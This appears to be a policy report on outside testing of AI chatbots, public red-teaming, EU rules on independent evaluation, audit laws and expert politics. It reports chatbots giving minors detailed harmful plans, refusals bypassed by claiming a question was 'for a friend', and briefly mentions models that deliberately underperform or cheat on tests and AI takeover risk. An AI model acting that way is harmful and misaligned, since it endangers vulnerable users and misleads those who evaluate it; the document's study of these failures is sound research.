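Groups that test chatbots can't get teenagers' conversations through public records requests, so they usually have to create the conversations themselves. In the summer of 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate and disinformation, invented three 13-year-olds for its report *Fake Friend* (2025): one depressed, one fixated on losing weight, and one curious about alcohol and drugs. They wrote 20 prompts for each, opened ChatGPT accounts in the teenagers' names and held conversations of up to two hours. When ChatGPT refused to answer, they could often get an answer by saying that the question was for a friend or a presentation.

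Because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, the researchers also sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times through OpenAI's API, an interface that lets programmers send requests directly to a model. They read all 1,200 responses and labelled them harmful if they could result in injury or unsafe behaviour. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped settle disagreements.

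The researchers labelled 638 responses (53%) harmful. The share was 44% for suicide and self-harm, 50% for substance abuse and 66% for eating disorders. Almost half of the harmful responses also suggested a way to continue the conversation. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the exchanges with the invented teenagers and found that ChatGPT typically gave warnings but then provided detailed, personalised plans, according to PBS. OpenAI replied that it was still working on how the chatbot responds in sensitive situations.

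The researchers chose prompts about dangerous subjects, so the 53% is not the share of teenagers' conversations that go wrong. The prompts also varied in seriousness. One asked for help hiding drunkenness at school, while another asked whether steroids make people taller, which a doctor could answer without harming anyone. The researchers collected the responses behind the percentage through the API, not from the accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

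The sample is also smaller than it looks. Only 36 of the 60 prompts ever produced a harmful response through the API, and ChatGPT answered those harmfully in 638 of 720 attempts, or about nine times in ten. Sending each prompt 20 times showed that the failures were consistent, but it showed little about how ChatGPT would answer different questions. If the 60 prompts were a random sample of such questions, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points, compared with about 3 for 1,200 independent questions.

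Unlike many laboratory evaluations, the *Fake Friend* report prints every prompt, the model settings and the rule for labelling responses. An evaluator could use it to fill in much of an audit card, and a critic could repeat the test.

In October 2025, the Center compared GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o. Futurism reported that GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 of 120 prompts and GPT-4o to 52, which the Center presented as evidence that the new model was more dangerous. This evidence is weak, because a gap of this size would arise by chance about one time in six if the answers were independent. GPT-4o's own result also fell from 53% in the first test to 43% in the second, a difference as large as the one between the two models.

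Comparisons across many products can be more convincing. In late 2025 the Center and CNN posed as 13-year-old boys planning violent attacks and tested ten chatbots in 18 scenarios, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Perplexity assisted in every response and Meta AI in 97%, while Anthropic's Claude discouraged the user in 76%, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Gizmodo described the study as limited in scope and statistical rigour. But differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, and they suggest that a commercial chatbot can refuse such requests much more often than most do.

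### The dispute over parental alerts

OpenAI released ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, with alerts to warn parents about dangerous conversations. Common Sense Media's testers sent more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch, and experts reviewed the responses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). Common Sense Media rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" in early October.

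KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) reports that the chatbot refused sexual role-play and that its answers in a crisis were generally shorter and better than before. But it failed to refer teenagers to professional help in more than a quarter of the cases where the testers thought it should have. It also fell short of Common Sense Media's 95% benchmark on three of five severe harms, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think*.

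OpenAI and Common Sense Media disagreed most about the alerts. Testers linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parents' accounts and had conversations of up to an hour about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, but none of these produced an alert. Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026) reports that four alerts arrived in wider testing, all from accounts with longer histories. OpenAI explained that alerts start working only three hours after a parent links the accounts, so most of the testing might have ended too early. Common Sense Media replied that only some of its accounts were within the three hours.

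If even a few older accounts failed to send an alert about an explicit conversation, OpenAI's explanation is incomplete. But failures within the first three hours are weak evidence of how the alerts work for a family that set them up last month. Common Sense Media could settle much of the dispute by publishing when it linked each account and held each conversation, or by repeating the test a day after linking the accounts. The delay may also matter to parents, since those who set up the controls because of a crisis would get no warning for the first three hours.

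### Public red-teaming

Groups can also ask members of the public to do the testing. The best-known early attempt was in August 2023 at DEF CON, an annual hacking conference in Las Vegas. Leading AI developers took part in the event, which the White House had announced in May. The organisers, including the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, recruited mainly from the conference crowd but also brought in college students and community groups that rarely attend.

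More than 2,200 people took part. Each had 50 minutes at a laptop to attack models from eight developers, without knowing which company had made which model. Participants chose from 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or state something false. One student got a model to say that 9 + 10 = 21. Participants submitted the conversations they thought had succeeded, and judges decided whether to award points. Humane Intelligence published a report on more than 17,000 conversations the following spring. By then, several developers had released newer models.

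*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), a study of DEF CON and other events by the research institute Data & Society, argues that the public should do more than attack systems companies have already built, and that it matters who decides what counts as harm. At DEF CON, the organisers had largely decided what counted as harm in advance. Participants who wanted points had reason to make a model fail at a listed challenge, but little reason to object to, for example, a local benefits office using a chatbot at all.

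The 50-minute sessions were also poorly suited to finding faults that may take weeks to develop, like the one at issue in the Adam Raine case. Participants tested general models rather than a particular product in a school or hospital, so they could find a false medical claim but could not learn whether a busy nurse would notice it.

In January 2024 the AI Democracy Projects, led by the social scientist Alondra Nelson and Julia Angwin, one of the reporters behind the COMPAS analysis, asked election officials and other experts to judge five models' answers to voters' questions. None of the models correctly explained that Texas law forbids wearing a MAGA hat to vote. A hacker from another state might well miss that mistake, which a Texas election official would recognise immediately. The following month, participants at an event in Tulsa's historically Black Greenwood district attacked models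 and discussed how people might use them in areas of Black life.

The purpose of an event also affects how people use its findings. A developer can use a successful attack to retrain the model or count it towards a failure rate. A tenants' group might use the same conversation to ask whether a landlord should let a chatbot answer complaints about heating. A failure rate is of little use to the tenants, so organisers who want to serve both groups need to keep the conversations and the participants' explanations.

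### What affected people know

The case for involving affected people starts from the idea that harm often depends on how people use a system. In September 2024 the American government's AI Safety Institute met researchers and civil society groups to ask what it should test. The Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) records one participant's view that safety is "not a model property" but concerns how a model interacts with people and its surroundings. Testers therefore need to examine where people use a model as well as what it can do, and affected people are often the first to know which situations testers should look for.

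COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, had a problem that testing the software alone might have missed. Among defendants with high scores, 61.2% of men reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women, so a judge who read the same score in the same way for both would overestimate the women's risk. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but ProPublica found that Broward County did not use it. A public defender with many female clients might have noticed the problem, but she would still have needed data to confirm it.

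Participants in the listening session wanted anthropologists and linguists to help test models in less widely used languages, because a model that misunderstands a phrase may answer a request it should refuse. An engineer who doesn't speak the language can translate an English list of dangerous prompts, but the translation won't include local teenagers' slang for drugs.

This argument is weaker for some dangerous capabilities. If a model gives instructions for making a pathogen more infectious, most people can't tell whether the instructions would work, and anyone who can should not publish the details to prove it. Evaluators may also need a version of the model without safeguards, which a developer has good reason not to give to 2,000 people at a conference. A small group of vetted specialists with restricted access is safer and more informative for these tests.

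Specialists can sometimes test AI systems outside a laboratory. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) describes a New York Times report on biosecurity experts who tested publicly available chatbots and got alarmingly detailed answers. The experts needed their scientific knowledge but no special access. Their results don't show whether the answers would help someone without scientific training. A controlled test of that would require volunteers who lack such training.

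The two approaches mostly address different questions. Specialists can test whether a model has dangerous knowledge, while a parent, a claimant or a nurse can say where a working product is likely to hurt someone. Disagreement starts when the two approaches compete for the same funding and access to developers.

### Why outside testing is difficult

Even groups with the right knowledge often can't examine the system they care about. The Center for Countering Digital Hate used the API for its large test because sending 1,200 prompts by hand would have taken too long. It chose the version closest to the one in ChatGPT, but the API gave a harmful answer at least once to 36 prompts, compared with 45 in the ChatGPT conversations with invented teenagers. The Center suggested that hidden instructions in ChatGPT might make it more compliant, but only OpenAI could check them. The Center's researchers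 had also pushed past refusals in the conversations, which could explain some of the difference.

Funding affects both the size of a test and its independence. Testing is expensive because people must read thousands of responses, and clinicians must judge those about suicide or eating disorders. Business Today reported that Common Sense Media's AI testing institute gets some of its funding from the industry, including the OpenAI Foundation and companies whose products it assesses. The institute says its evaluations are independent, and its harsh rating of ChatGPT for Teens supports that. A funder could still influence which products or problems the institute doesn't test.

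Testers may also break a company's terms of use by opening accounts under false names or asking for forbidden material. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and other researchers called for a "safe harbor", a promise by AI companies not to sue good-faith testers or suspend their accounts. The Center reported that OpenAI took no action against the accounts of its invented teenagers, though it presented this as a failure to enforce the rules. The social network X sued the Center in 2023 over its research on hate speech. A federal judge dismissed the case the following year, but the Center still had to pay for its defence.

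Testing an AI system for some harms could itself be a crime. In many countries, a child-protection group can't lawfully check whether an image generator will produce sexual pictures of children. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised testers, including child-safety organisations, make such checks.

Finally, results go out of date quickly. The Center published its test of GPT-4o in August 2025, the month OpenAI launched GPT-5. When it published results for GPT-5 in October, OpenAI objected that they didn't reflect improvements made earlier that month. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that an update on 3 October had reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. OpenAI measured this itself, and outsiders would have needed another test to check it.

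One solution is to repeat the same test on each new model, and the Center planned to test the next version of ChatGPT, according to Better Internet for Kids (2026). But a developer can train its model on published prompts, which would improve the score without necessarily making the chatbot safer for a child who words the question differently. A group could guard against this by publishing half of its prompts and keeping the other half secret. Critics could then inspect the method, and a much better score on the published half would suggest that the developer had trained its model for the test.

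### What groups asked the government to do

The September 2024 listening session shows what outside groups wanted from a government with better access than theirs. They asked the AI Safety Institute to explain its mission more clearly and to examine present harms, such as biased language models and failures in water systems, as well as security risks. They wanted it to publish how models reached their results, not only the results, and to let outsiders see what developers changed after a test. They also proposed a shared system for reporting AI harms, with incentives for civil society groups to contribute.

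It covers a fairly narrow part of civil society. About half of the 15 organisations listed were universities or academic institutes, and the others included Mozilla, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the National Fair Housing Alliance. The list included no union, church or child-safety group, although the participants called for a wider range of people to take part.

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it towards national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. These risks are serious, and specialists need restricted access to study them. But the change left the institute less room to study the everyday harms that many participants had wanted it to address.

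Groups that test for those harms have found state governments more receptive. Common Sense Media sponsored California's Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, and tested ChatGPT for Teens against three of the law's requirements before they take effect in July 2027. In November 2026 Oregon sued OpenAI, alleging that it endangered children and misled parents about ChatGPT's safety. The Center for Countering Digital Hate said its *Fake Friend* research was helping the state's case, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). If the case goes far enough, Oregon's lawyers could demand OpenAI's records of how often its safeguards failed, which campaign groups have had to estimate by posing as children.

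## What experts decide when an issue stays technical

Specialists, officials and companies settle most technical questions about AI safety among themselves. European rules, for example, contain a clause on how long an AI company must search for an outside evaluator before it may release a model without one. Far fewer people would follow an argument about that clause than would understand a complaint that ChatGPT failed to warn a parent.

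### Salience and complexity

In 1986 the American political scientist William Gormley argued that the politics of regulation depends on how salient and how complex an issue is. An issue is complex if people need specialist knowledge to deal with it. He named each combination after the place where its politics typically happens. The AI examples in this table were placed for this report, since Gormley wrote long before AI regulation was an issue.

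| | Low complexity | High complexity |
|---|---|---|
| **High salience** | **Hearing room politics.** Elected politicians and citizen groups dominate. *Chatbot child safety, data centres* | **Operating room politics.** Senior officials and technical professionals dominate, while politicians watch closely. *AI agents that escape from tests* |
| **Low salience** | **Street-level politics.** Junior officials dominate, along with the firms they deal with. *Checking that a company filed a safety report on time* | **Board room politics.** Business and its technical experts dominate, along with senior officials. *Evaluation thresholds, interpretability* |

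An evaluation threshold is a test result that triggers a consequence, such as tighter security or a delayed release. Few voters have an opinion on where to set it. Few have opinions on interpretability either, although there is so little regulation of it that hardly anyone is making regulatory decisions about it. Data centres raise hard questions about electricity grids, but neighbours can object to the noise without answering any of them.

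An issue can also be split into a political part and a technical part. After Adam Raine's death, the Senate held hearings on child safety, while the weakening of safeguards in long conversations remained a matter for OpenAI's engineers. Politicians could legislate on age limits and parental controls without understanding the technical fault.

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on company takeovers in Europe and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, because voters weren't interested and both legislators and journalists relied on managers' knowledge of how companies work. Culpepper calls this "quiet politics", policymaking on issues few people notice, where organised experts and business have the most influence. Managers have a much harder time when the public is angry, as it often is about executive pay.

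Experts can also have influence of their own. In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. His best-known example is the Mediterranean clean-up, in which ecologists persuaded governments to control more sources of pollution than they had first intended. Governments turn to such a network when they don't understand a problem and the network's members agree on the answer. Both an AI company's engineers and its critics might belong to one, so quiet politics doesn't always favour industry.

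### Who takes part in technical decisions

Research on the European Union supports half of Gormley's grid fairly well. *Bandwagons and Quiet Corners in Regulatory Governance*, by Braun, Albareda and colleagues, identified 2,656 organisations that took part in consultations on 47 EU regulations from 2015 and 2016. The number per regulation ranged from one to 341, with a median of 109. Regulations that were the subject of more articles in five EU-wide news outlets, the study's measure of salience, attracted more organisations and a wider mix of them, including firms, unions and citizen groups.

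Coverage had a moderate effect on the number of organisations involved. In the researchers' fullest model, the coefficient on the logarithm of coverage was 0.258. If they used natural logarithms, as is usual, doubling the coverage multiplies the expected number of organisations by 2^0.258, or about 1.2. A regulation that would have attracted 109 organisations would attract about 130. Some of the effect may run the other way, because organisations that get involved tend to contact reporters.

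Complexity mattered less than the grid suggests. More complex regulations attracted slightly more organisations, but this link weakened once the researchers accounted for other factors, and complexity made no clear difference to the mix of organisations. However, the researchers measured complexity crudely, by how hard a proposal was to read. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. That rule is easy to read, but few people could say whether the number should be ten times higher.

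*Salience and Complexity in Supranational Policymaking* (Neshkova, 2014) followed 60 proposals by the European Commission, the EU's executive, and estimated how much the Commission changed them at the request of regional and local politicians. The Commission was less responsive when an issue required expertise. The politicians were elected, and a volunteer group with no technical staff would probably have less influence.

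Even when an issue attracts many organisations, officials may listen mainly to people they know. Albareda, Braun and Fraussen (2023), in *Explaining why public officials perceive interest groups as influential*, asked Commission officials about 103 prominent groups involved in 28 proposals. Officials considered groups more influential if they offered technical expertise or could show political support. Being a familiar partner also mattered more on issues that attracted many organisations, which the researchers think is because officials with too much information fall back on contacts they trust. The study recorded officials' impressions, not who changed the text, but a campaigner who joins an issue along with many others could still find it hard to get noticed.

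The US Congress seems to delegate more decisions to agencies on issues that get little public attention. Lavertu (2013) studied major federal laws from 1947 to 1992 and found that, by one measure, laws on such issues contained 48% more provisions delegating decisions.

Public attention doesn't necessarily push experts aside. Van Ballaert, in *The politics behind the consultation of expert groups*, found that expert groups helped prepare 33.5% of 260 European Commission proposals, and that a proposal's salience made no significant difference to whether they were involved. In the United States, *Science Use in Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2015) found that agencies cited more science when justifying regulations that attracted more political attention. The agencies may have wanted to make better decisions or to defend the regulations in court. Either way, a campaign that draws public attention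 to an evaluation rule would not necessarily reduce the role of expert evaluators.

Outsiders can supply expertise through written comments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. This contrasts with earlier research, which had warned that well-resourced companies could gain an advantage by submitting large amounts of technical information.

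This is encouraging for civil society, but citing papers doesn't necessarily influence regulators. A company can describe its own unpublished tests without citing anything, and regulators may value that more than a list of papers they could have found themselves. The researchers also excluded 10,452 submissions shorter than two pages, about 80% of them from individuals. That was reasonable in a study of evidence, but it shows how little most members of the public contribute to the kind of record regulators take seriously. Tran and colleagues also cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

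### How Europe settled its rule on outside evaluation

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, but it leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice. Following the code is the simplest way for companies to show they comply with the Act. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, most of them academics or policy researchers. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures to reduce risk. Nearly 1,000 people took part in the opening online meeting on 30 September 2024, including representatives of AI developers, other businesses, universities, copyright holders and civil society.

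The first draft, in November 2024, asked companies to allow independent experts to assess their models "as appropriate", which left a lot to the companies. The third draft, in March 2025, made outside assessment the normal requirement before release, with exceptions. Companies objected that this went further than the AI Act itself. The final code, published on 10 July 2025, kept the requirement in its chapter on safety and security. Suitably qualified outside evaluators must test a model for systemic risks unless one of two exceptions applies:

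- The model is at least as safe as a comparable one whose risks the company has already assessed.
- The company has looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and has failed to appoint any.

A company that uses the second exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The final code also asks signatories to give outside evaluators free access after release and not to retaliate against those who test responsibly. Many of the outside groups that test chatbots have wanted such a promise, but these provisions cover evaluators of systemic risk, so a children's charity may not qualify.

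Civil society groups objected both to how the Commission ran the process and to what the code left out. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, complained in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that the big AI developers could discuss the drafts with the chairs at special workshops. Many other participants had to rely on written comments and large online meetings, where they could vote for one another's questions. There was good reason to consult developers separately, because they would have to apply the rules and knew things about their models that nobody else did. The same reasoning would also justify special workshops with people the models might harm.

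We therefore can't infer much about access from the total of 1,000 participants. Better figures exist for another expert venue, the European committee that writes technical standards for the AI Act. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, companies and consultancies supplied 55% of the committee's 143 members in early 2025, while civil society supplied 9%. Counting the hours each side spent with the code's chairs would show whether the code had a similar imbalance.

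The other main objection was about which risks companies had to assess. Groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology complained that the third draft put discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights on its optional list of systemic risks, not its compulsory one. The final code names only four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also consider threats to fundamental rights when they look for further risks.

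The text on outside evaluation became stricter while the industry was lobbying against it. This looks more like the influence of what Haas calls an epistemic community than simple capture by business, because several of the chairs specialised in AI risk and had long supported outside testing. The same explanation would account for the four compulsory risks, which are close to the ones those specialists study. Groups that work on discrimination lacked the industry's access, and their concerns didn't match the chairs' professional interests.

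OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several others signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign at all.

### What an audit law leaves to auditors

An audit law can be short because it leaves most of the difficult decisions to others. American states took up AI audits in 2026, with SB 315 in Illinois and a registry of AI auditors in California. A registry can help the public identify auditors and make it easier to report misconduct, but being listed doesn't show that an auditor could detect a model that deliberately underperforms during tests.

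Suppose a law requires an independent auditor to check each year whether a company follows its own safety plan. The auditor still has to decide how many tests to repeat, what access to demand, which departures from the plan are serious, and what to do if the company has fully followed a bad plan. Financial auditors face similar questions but have accounting standards that are decades old, while AI auditors still disagree about whether to count cheating as failure.

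New York City has more experience than most places. Since July 2023 it has enforced a law that employers who use automated hiring tools must get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

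If the tool selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.6. The law defines how to calculate this ratio but sets no minimum. Employers also judge for themselves whether their software influences decisions enough to fall under the law. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, since some may have decided it didn't apply to them.

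### Evaluators who want more evaluation

The specialists who advise on audit rules may also earn a living from audits. Leicht points out that many prominent evaluation organisations share funders with supposedly independent policy groups that want the law to require evaluations. These groups are in effect lobbying for work for the evaluators. He expects opponents of regulation to exploit this, and thinks it should worry anyone who wants evaluations to matter in policy.

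Leicht's main example is SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have made developers hire an outside auditor every year. The lobbying arm of Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, and Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, which sells AI safety testing. After critics pointed this out, he gave up his shares and challenged venture capitalists who opposed the bill to give up their own investments in AI. Leicht thinks this solved the problem, but that the bill had already lost some support because of the episode.

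Hendrycks's reply has some merit, because opponents of the bill had far more money at stake than he did. But their larger conflict of interest doesn't remove his. A better defence is that people usually go into evaluation because they already think AI is dangerous, and few people outside the field know enough to write sensible rules on it. Similarly, doctors who want more cancer screening may work in screening clinics. Their evidence can still be right, but readers should want the recommendation to state where they work.

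Leicht proposes to separate the two jobs. Evaluators would become more ordinary, less mission-driven businesses, while government institutes and civil society groups with no stake in the industry would hire them and direct their work. This would remove one conflict, but it could create another if AI companies became the main customers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed.

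An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a solution. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were above it. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and other economists randomly selected a group of factories, assigned their auditors by lot, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common fund, and had some readings retaken as a check. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

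A government could charge AI companies a fee and assign evaluators to them in the same way. The repeat checks would be harder to copy. A second inspector can measure the smoke from the same chimney, but two competent evaluators can get very different results from the same model by using different tools or prompts.

### Experts who inform and experts who campaign

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke distinguished between roles that experts can take in politics. An issue advocate uses evidence to argue for a particular policy. An honest broker sets out the possible policies and the evidence on each, so that somebody else can choose. Suppose a senator asks an evaluator what to do about a model that cheats on its tests. An issue advocate might tell her to stop its release. An honest broker would describe a delay, a limited release and a full release, and what could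 go wrong with each.

Pielke accepts the roles of both advocate and broker but objects to advocates who pretend that science alone has settled a political question. Tran and colleagues use the same distinction to interpret public comments. A long list of citations doesn't make someone a broker, however, because an advocate can choose forty papers that all support the same position.

The distinction causes trouble for AI evaluators, because ending each evaluation with a recommendation, as Leicht wants, would push them towards advocacy. He partly avoids this by suggesting that somebody else could combine the results of several evaluations and make the recommendation. Bengio has publicly taken both roles, helping to draft rules for the EU as an independent chair and signing statements that demand particular policies. This is not dishonest, since his opinions are well known, but a company that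 disliked the rules could use his signatures to question his neutrality.

These public statements have become more specific over time. The extinction statement of May 2023 was a single sentence that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. It proposed no specific action, which helps explain why people who would have disagreed about almost any law were willing to sign. The October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence, at least until certain conditions were met. By July 2026, expert statements had turned to the speed of development, as the title of *Pacing the Frontier* suggests.

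A signature shows that someone was willing to support a text in public, which can be valuable evidence, especially if the signatory has something to lose. Officials also find it harder to dismiss a danger as science fiction when the first people to warn of it are respected in their field. The extinction statement probably made existential risk harder to dismiss, much as Jakob Kellenberger's speech did for autonomous weapons.

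The number of signatures is much less informative, because nobody knows how many people saw the text and declined to sign. In July 2023, BCS, the British professional body for computing, published an open letter calling AI a force for good and not a threat to humanity. More than 1,300 people signed it. This letter and the text from two months earlier had gone to different people, so their signature counts don't show that experts changed their minds in between. Signatures also don't show why people signed. An executive may fear extinction, hope for rules that suit his company, or both.

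### Why AI experts disagree

Surveys can include people who would never sign a letter. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people who had studied or worked in machine learning, most of them academics. P(doom) is slang for someone's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Respondents rated how well they knew various technical terms and how much they agreed with nine statements. They then read a short text and rated the statements again.

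The respondents' answers formed two clusters. One group tended to see AI as a controllable tool. They thought future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off an AI that behaved badly, and that others exaggerated the risk of catastrophe. The other group tended to see advanced AI as an agent that people might not be able to control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

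Respondents agreed more about what researchers should do. About 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought safety work often slowed progress and wasted time. 43% thought people overstated catastrophic risks, but someone can believe that and still want researchers to be concerned about them.

Field found that respondents who knew less about safety research were less worried. Only 15% of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors) thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Many respondents knew little about safety research. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" at least fairly well. It refers to the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to want some of the same things, such as not being switched off. The abstract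 overstates this result by saying that only 21% had heard of the term.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. That is possible, but people who already fear AI are also more likely to read about its dangers. The correlations were small too. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, reading the short texts should have changed some minds, but it had no clear effect. A few pages may be too little, though, to change a view someone has held for years.

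The sample was small and not very representative. About 10% of the 1,090 people who received the survey by email answered it, and people interested in the subject were probably more likely to do so. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported the study. The survey is therefore better evidence that the two outlooks exist than of how common they are.

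AI experts as a whole aren't an epistemic community in Haas's sense, because they don't share beliefs about what would cause a catastrophe. A smaller group of safety specialists might be one. Officials who choose advisers from that group will hear more agreement than they would from the whole field. If they choose only product engineers, they may hear a different kind of agreement. Officials can therefore settle part of the question through their choice of experts, before the experts meet.

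### Who should decide

The case for leaving evaluation rules to experts is strongest where mistakes are easy to make and hard for others to see. If a legislature wrote a test into law, the test might be useless a year later because every model had learned to pass it. Specialists can revise a test more quickly, and they can discuss dangerous biological details that would be reckless to publish. They are also less likely to change a threshold because of a week of bad press. Many democracies let central banks set interest rates for similar reasons, though their parliaments can still change the banks' instructions.

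The political scientist Robert Dahl made the democratic objection to expert control in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). He argued that decisions about nuclear strategy need technical knowledge but also moral judgement about which risks to accept and for whose benefit, and that experts have no special claim to that judgement. *Deciding how to respond* (2025) argues similarly that when an AI problem is ambiguous or people disagree about it, a purely technical approach to policy reaches its limits and policymakers also need public deliberation.

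Even if the public decides how much risk to accept and leaves the measuring to experts, the experts still make choices about risk when they measure. Suppose parliament decides that a company must restrict any model that doubles a beginner's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task from 10% to 20%. Evaluators give the task to 20 volunteers with the model and 20 without it. Four people succeed with the model and two without it, so the success rate has doubled, but a difference of two people could easily be luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real increase of this size, the evaluators would need about 200 volunteers in each group.

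Somebody has to decide what happens when a safety test gives an unclear result. If the company may release the model unless the test proves danger, a small test helps the company because it is less likely to detect a problem. If the company must prove safety, the same test could keep a harmless model off the market. Specialists can explain this to parliament, but statistics can't determine whether releasing a dangerous model is worse than blocking a harmless one. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves a similar choice largely to the companies, which set their own criteria for acceptable risk and have to justify them to the AI Office.

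American utility regulation offers one way to bring the public's interests into such decisions without requiring everyone to learn statistics. In *Policy, Politics, and Public Utility Regulation*, Gormley (1983) distinguished citizen groups from what he called proxy advocates, officials such as a state consumer counsel who represent the public in technical hearings. He expected citizen groups to be effective when issues were not very technical. In *Alternative Perspectives on Intergovernmental Relations*, he recalled that both kinds of advocate had been very active in three quarters of the states and effective in some areas but not others. He also warned that neither was guaranteed to be representative or responsible.

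A proxy advocate could represent the public when officials negotiate rules for evaluating AI, with enough staff to read the drafts and enough independence to oppose the companies. She might have asked the drafters of the European code why 20 working days was long enough to look for an evaluator. She would also need a way to find out what the public wanted, since few people have thought about the question.

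## Whether public pressure helps technical safety policy

A proxy advocate can ask for a stricter safety test, but companies may refuse, and politicians may decide the issue isn't worth arguing over. Some campaigners believe only public demand will change that, while some specialists believe public demand would lead to worse rules or no rules at all.

The evidence is easy to misread because a campaign can succeed at one thing and fail at another. A march or a parliamentary debate draws attention to a risk, but most bills that get attention never pass. A new law also doesn't guarantee that companies will improve their technical practice by testing their models more thoroughly, fixing more faults or holding back a dangerous release.

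### Why some campaigners want a movement

AI companies could already be safer than they are. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how they manage risk, and the highest score it had given by mid-2026 was 35%, to Anthropic. A company that adopted every good practice SaferAI had found at any of its competitors would have scored 59%. Companies could close that gap without new research if they had a reason to adopt practices their competitors already use.

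Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has tried to estimate how much political will could reduce the risk of an AI takeover. He tentatively put the chance at about 45% if governments and companies try about as hard as they do now, and at about 7% under a strong international agreement that slows development. He later raised the lower figure to about 19%. These are one person's judgements, and the large revision suggests he isn't very sure of them, but even the revised figures imply that such an agreement could more than halve the risk.

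Campaigners also point to the lobbying on the other side. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza used British government disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025 to count at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters, compared with about one for ControlAI. The count shows whom ministers hear from most, but it doesn't prove undue influence, because meeting companies is part of a minister's job.

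Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, also blames the specialists. Alfour, who devised ControlAI's strategy, thinks most politicians have never heard the argument about superintelligence. In his view, think tanks that worry about sounding respectable are trying to persuade politicians before telling them what the argument is.

### Why Leicht opposes one

Leicht's September 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* makes the best-known case against a mass movement. He values public support for AI regulation but doesn't want safety groups and their funders to organise it into a movement.

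He expects such a movement to drift, because nobody yet knows which policies will work for long. People who joined to demand a pause at the level of GPT-4, or strict rules for every model trained with more than 10^25 operations, would now be defending an unworkable demand, and members often see a change of demand as betrayal. Road-safety campaigners can move from seatbelts to car design to speed limits because they can measure their progress in road deaths, but AI campaigners have no similar count to show whether the risk of losing control of AI has fallen.

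Leicht also expects other causes to take over the movement. Most people would join because of jobs, the environment or a dislike of technology companies, and those subjects are easier to campaign on. A politician could then satisfy public demand for "AI regulation" with a law that does nothing for technical safety.

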